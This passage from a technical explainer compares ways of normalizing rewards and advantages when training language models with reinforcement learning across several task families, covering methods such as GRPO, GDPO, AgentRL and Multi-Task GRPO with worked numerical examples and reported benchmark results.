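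The two responses to prompt 2b are five times closer in score than those to 2a, and dividing by each prompt's standard deviation removes this difference. Dividing by one figure for the whole batch keeps every ratio, so it can't correct for a family whose scorer uses a larger unit. The two family-level methods agree on the second family but differ by a factor of four on the first.

Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, explain why the root mean square is the better choice. The variance of all the rewards in a family has two parts:

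total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' means.

In the first family, this is 0.17 = 0.01 + 0.16. Once we have subtracted each prompt's mean, only the 0.01 affects the size of the update. The 0.16 arises because 1a is easier than 1b. Dividing by the standard deviation of all rewards therefore shrinks a family's advantages merely because its prompts vary in difficulty. Lv and colleagues use

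σ_family = √( (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_n²)/n ),

where σ₁ to σ_n are the standard deviations of the rewards on the family's n prompts.

They trained models to work with long documents, using nine task families with different scoring rules, such as exact match for short answers and word overlap for summaries. To measure how evenly each method treats the families, they computed the average absolute advantage in each family, then divided the standard deviation of these nine averages by their mean. This ratio was 0.54 when advantages were not divided by a standard deviation, 0.34 when they were divided by each prompt's standard deviation, and 0.18 when they were divided by each family's, σ_family. The last figure is low largely because dividing by σ_family gives every family the same root mean square advantage.

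On a scale from 0 to 1, pass/fail scores have the largest variance possible for a given mean. Lv and colleagues expect graded scores to produce larger gradients than pass/fail scores because graded scores vary more, but that can be true only if the means differ, for example because the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails the pass/fail prompts.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method raised the average on six long-document benchmarks from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0. It gained 4.5 points on a test of reasoning over many documents and lost 2.0 on a retrieval test. The full method also reweights advantages by difficulty, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the family denominator. If p is the share of responses scoring above a smoothed average, the method multiplies positive advantages by exp(0.5 − p) and divides negative ones by the same factor.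 The benchmark average was below GRPO's when the smoothed average depended only on the prompt (61.5) or only on the family (61.3).

### Normalizing advantages within a task

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, trained a single model on five kinds of task that take many steps, including database queries, household chores in a text simulation and online shopping. Every token, or piece of a word, that the model generates has an advantage Â. For each task, they take all the token advantages in the batch and compute

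Ã = (Â − μ_task)/σ_task.

If each Â is a reward minus its prompt's mean, differences in difficulty between prompts don't inflate σ_task, although long responses count for more because they contain more tokens. If Â has already gone through GRPO's division, dividing by σ_task mainly corrects for silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward. If a share f of a task's groups is silent and all responses are equally long, σ_task is √(1 − f). When three quarters of the groups are silent, dividing by σ_task therefore doubles the advantages in the rest. This makes up for only part of the missing signal, because the total size of the advantages is still half what it would be if no groups were silent.

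It is hard to tell how much this normalization helped. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, the full method had an average success rate of 65.0 percent. The results table lists 60.7 percent after removing a technique that mixes actions from newer and older versions of the model, then 59.4 percent after removing task normalization. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the second result is from removing both or only normalization. Normalization was worth 1.3 points in the first case and 5.6 points in the second.

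Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that normalization equalizes the scale of the tasks' updates but not their pace. They argue that the policy soon settles on a few actions on easy tasks while it is still exploring on hard ones, and that the two kinds of update interfere with each other. Their method limits how far one update can move the policy, with a tighter limit for tasks on which the policy's randomness has fallen fastest. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached an average success rate of 54.3 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for their own run of the AgentRL method. The AgentRL paper reports 60.0 percent for the same base model, and the difference between the two AgentRL results is about three times the new method's gain. Hu and colleagues attribute that difference to changes in the code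 and limits on hardware, among other factors.

### Prompts that contribute no gradient

A family with many silent groups loses influence, as the pass/fail checkers did in the experiment by Raj and colleagues. If 80 percent of one family's groups are silent and 20 percent of another's, 50 prompts from each give 10 usable prompts from the first and 40 from the second. DAPO discards silent groups and draws replacements at random, which keeps this ratio of one to four.

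Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, set a target for the number of usable prompts from each task and keep sampling until they reach it or use up a fixed budget. To save time, they request more prompts from tasks with many silent groups. In the example, they would multiply the first family's share by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and the second's by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, up to a cap.

They also adjust the targets during training to help tasks that lag behind. The GRPO objective is a poor guide to which tasks these are, because it can be zero both when every response fails and when every response passes. Ramesh and colleagues instead combine a task's average reward J with its latest improvement I in the objective:

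s = I + λJ.

A task's weight rises when its s is below the weighted average over tasks. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the task with the lowest reward. When the weights depended on reward alone, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and a number puzzle called Countdown was almost ignored in training.

With nine sets of puzzles and λ = 1.2, the method's accuracy on the worst task was 16 percentage points higher than GRPO's and 6 points higher than DAPO's. Raising λ lowered average accuracy. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and pattern puzzles, the method took 5.5 hours to reach the worst-task accuracy that DAPO reached in 13.3 hours.

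This is a reasonable way to avoid neglecting a task, but it compares average rewards across tasks, so the "worst" task is the one with the lowest average on the scales its checkers use. If the checker for the pattern puzzles started giving partial credit, the average reward on those puzzles would rise and training would shift to other tasks, even though the policy's answers were no better.

### Adding several rewards for one response

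The same issue arises when developers sum several rewards for a single response. Suppose a response earns one point for following a required format and another for a correct answer. In a group of two, if the first response earns nothing and the second earns only the format point, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second earns both points instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1.

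Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward within the group before adding:

A = (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (r₂ − μ₂)/σ₂.

The advantages are then −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. (The paper uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which makes all these values 0.71 times as large.) Finally, GDPO standardizes the advantages over the whole batch so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards.

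They compared the methods on *tool calling*, where a model must write correctly formatted requests to other programs. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

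Liu and colleagues interpret the 0 percent as a sign of unstable training. The mismatch in units may also have contributed. Without division, a group whose responses differ only in format has much smaller advantages than one whose responses differ widely in correctness. GRPO's division makes the advantages equally large. Normalization seems to have helped here with a real difference in units, though the developers could also have rescaled the two rewards by hand.

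GDPO also did better than GRPO on mathematics with a length limit. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.8 percent of AIME competition problems right. It got 29.4 percent right after training with GDPO and 23.1 percent with GRPO. GDPO shortened the responses with almost no loss of accuracy, and the model exceeded the limit less often than with GRPO.

Normalizing each reward separately can change which response is better. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and one of the correct ones breaks the format. A correct answer then has a normalized score of +1 and a wrong one −1, while correct format has +0.38 and a format error −2.65. The correct answer with the format error gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.38 = −0.62, so training favors it, although both responses earned one point in total. With a weight of 0.8 on format, the wrong answer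 still scores higher (−0.70 against −1.12), although the weighted totals favor the correct one (1 against 0.8). GRPO's division never reverses the order of the totals. GDPO does here because format errors are rare in this group, so each one counts for more.

Weights were also an unreliable way to set priorities. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, but a 7-billion-parameter model still exceeded the length limit about as often. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, since it builds the priority into the reward itself. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

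### Changing only the normalization group

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, changed only the set of rewards used to compute the mean and standard deviation. They collected 5,543 attempts at 183 programming tasks through four *harnesses*, programs that give a model tools for reading, editing and testing code. They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same attempts. For each task, one copy used rewards normalized within each harness, and the other used rewards normalized across all four.

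If every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B, normalizing within harnesses gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Normalizing across them gives positive advantages to the attempts in A and negative ones to those in B. Overall, 55.1 percent of attempts had zero advantage when normalized within harnesses, and none did when normalized across them. With normalization across harnesses, a classifier that saw only an attempt's advantage identified its harness 4.5 percentage points more often than with shuffled labels. Advantages normalized within harnesses gave the classifier no detectable benefit.

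The extra nonzero advantages made little difference to performance. On new tasks in the four training harnesses, normalizing within harnesses improved the average success rate over the starting model by an estimated 0.48 percentage points, and normalizing across them improved it by 0.77. Neither method improved significantly on the starting model in a fifth harness that was not used in training. Over three pairs of training runs, normalizing across harnesses scored 0.16 points higher in that harness than normalizing within them, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.72. Success rates varied more between harnesses than between methods, with averages from 2.1 to 9.3 percent in the four training harnesses. Because the models solved so few tasks, stronger models might respond differently.

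The theory of baselines helps explain the small difference. The model's input includes the harness's instructions and tool outputs, so the same task in two harnesses amounts to two prompts. A difference in their average success is then a prompt offset, which adds noise to the policy gradient but doesn't change its expected value. The two methods still divide by different standard deviations, and the argument is only approximate here because both models trained on stored attempts at selected tasks.

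### Whether larger gradients mean more learning

Lv and colleagues derive their denominator by assuming that ∇log π, the direction that makes a response more likely, has a similar length for all responses. Rewards with equal spread should then produce gradients of similar size. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), Wu, Samanta and colleagues found that gradient size differed greatly between tasks even with GRPO's normalized advantages. They sampled the tasks equally often and estimated the squared length of each task's gradient, using only the model's last attention block to save computation. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a second experiment, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, so the arithmetic gradient was up to 5.7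 times as long.

Within a task, larger advantages generally came with larger gradients, but tasks with the same average advantage could have gradients of very different sizes. Neither average reward nor the length of prompts and responses explained these differences, and Wu, Samanta and colleagues leave their cause open.

Gradient size is a poor guide to where training will help most. Programming had the largest gradients but one of the smallest gains in training reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training despite its large gradients. When Wu, Samanta and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, for example from 62.0 to 60.5 percent on the four mixed tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model.

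Their measure of learning has its own scale problem because it compares gains in reward across tasks, which assumes that an increase of 0.1 means the same amount of learning in programming as in arithmetic. The sampling experiment is better evidence because it tests the effect on accuracy, although averaging accuracies also treats a percentage point as equally valuable in every task.

### Equal influence and comparable scores

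These methods can keep one task from dominating, but tasks can have equal influence in several senses. Lv and colleagues give all nine families advantages of similar size, but they sample uniformly from a dataset with 7,908 exact-match prompts and 120 summarization prompts, so exact match still has about 66 times as many chances to affect the policy as summarization. Zhang and colleagues repeat the smaller datasets so that every task appears about equally often. Ramesh and colleagues control the number of usable prompts. None of the three methods equalizes the lengths of the gradients.

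Even perfectly equal gradients would not make scores comparable. We can write a general rule for the advantage as

A = w_family (r − μ_prompt)/σ_family,

where w_family is a weight that the developer chooses. Setting every weight to 1 gives each family advantages of the same typical size. Leaving the scores undivided is equivalent to setting w_family = σ_family. Both are decisions about priorities.

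Suppose σ_family is 0.4 for proofs and 0.1 for poems, and a developer must choose between two versions of a policy. The first raises the average proof score by 0.08, and the second raises the average poem score by 0.04. Training on undivided scores favors the first version. Dividing by σ_family turns the gains into 0.2 and 0.4, so training favors the second. The same change of scale can also reverse the ranking of two models by average score.

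As with single prompts, the developer can't tell from the rewards whether the poem judge compresses its scale or the poems really are more alike than the proofs. Even if the developer knew the quality gains exactly, the better choice would still depend on how many users want proofs, how many want poems, and how much each improvement is worth to them.

Dividing by σ_family removes the influence of arbitrary score scales, so changing the poem judge's scale from 0–10 to 0–100 no longer changes the weights. But, as in GRPO, the unit of an advantage still depends on how much the scores of the current policy's responses vary.
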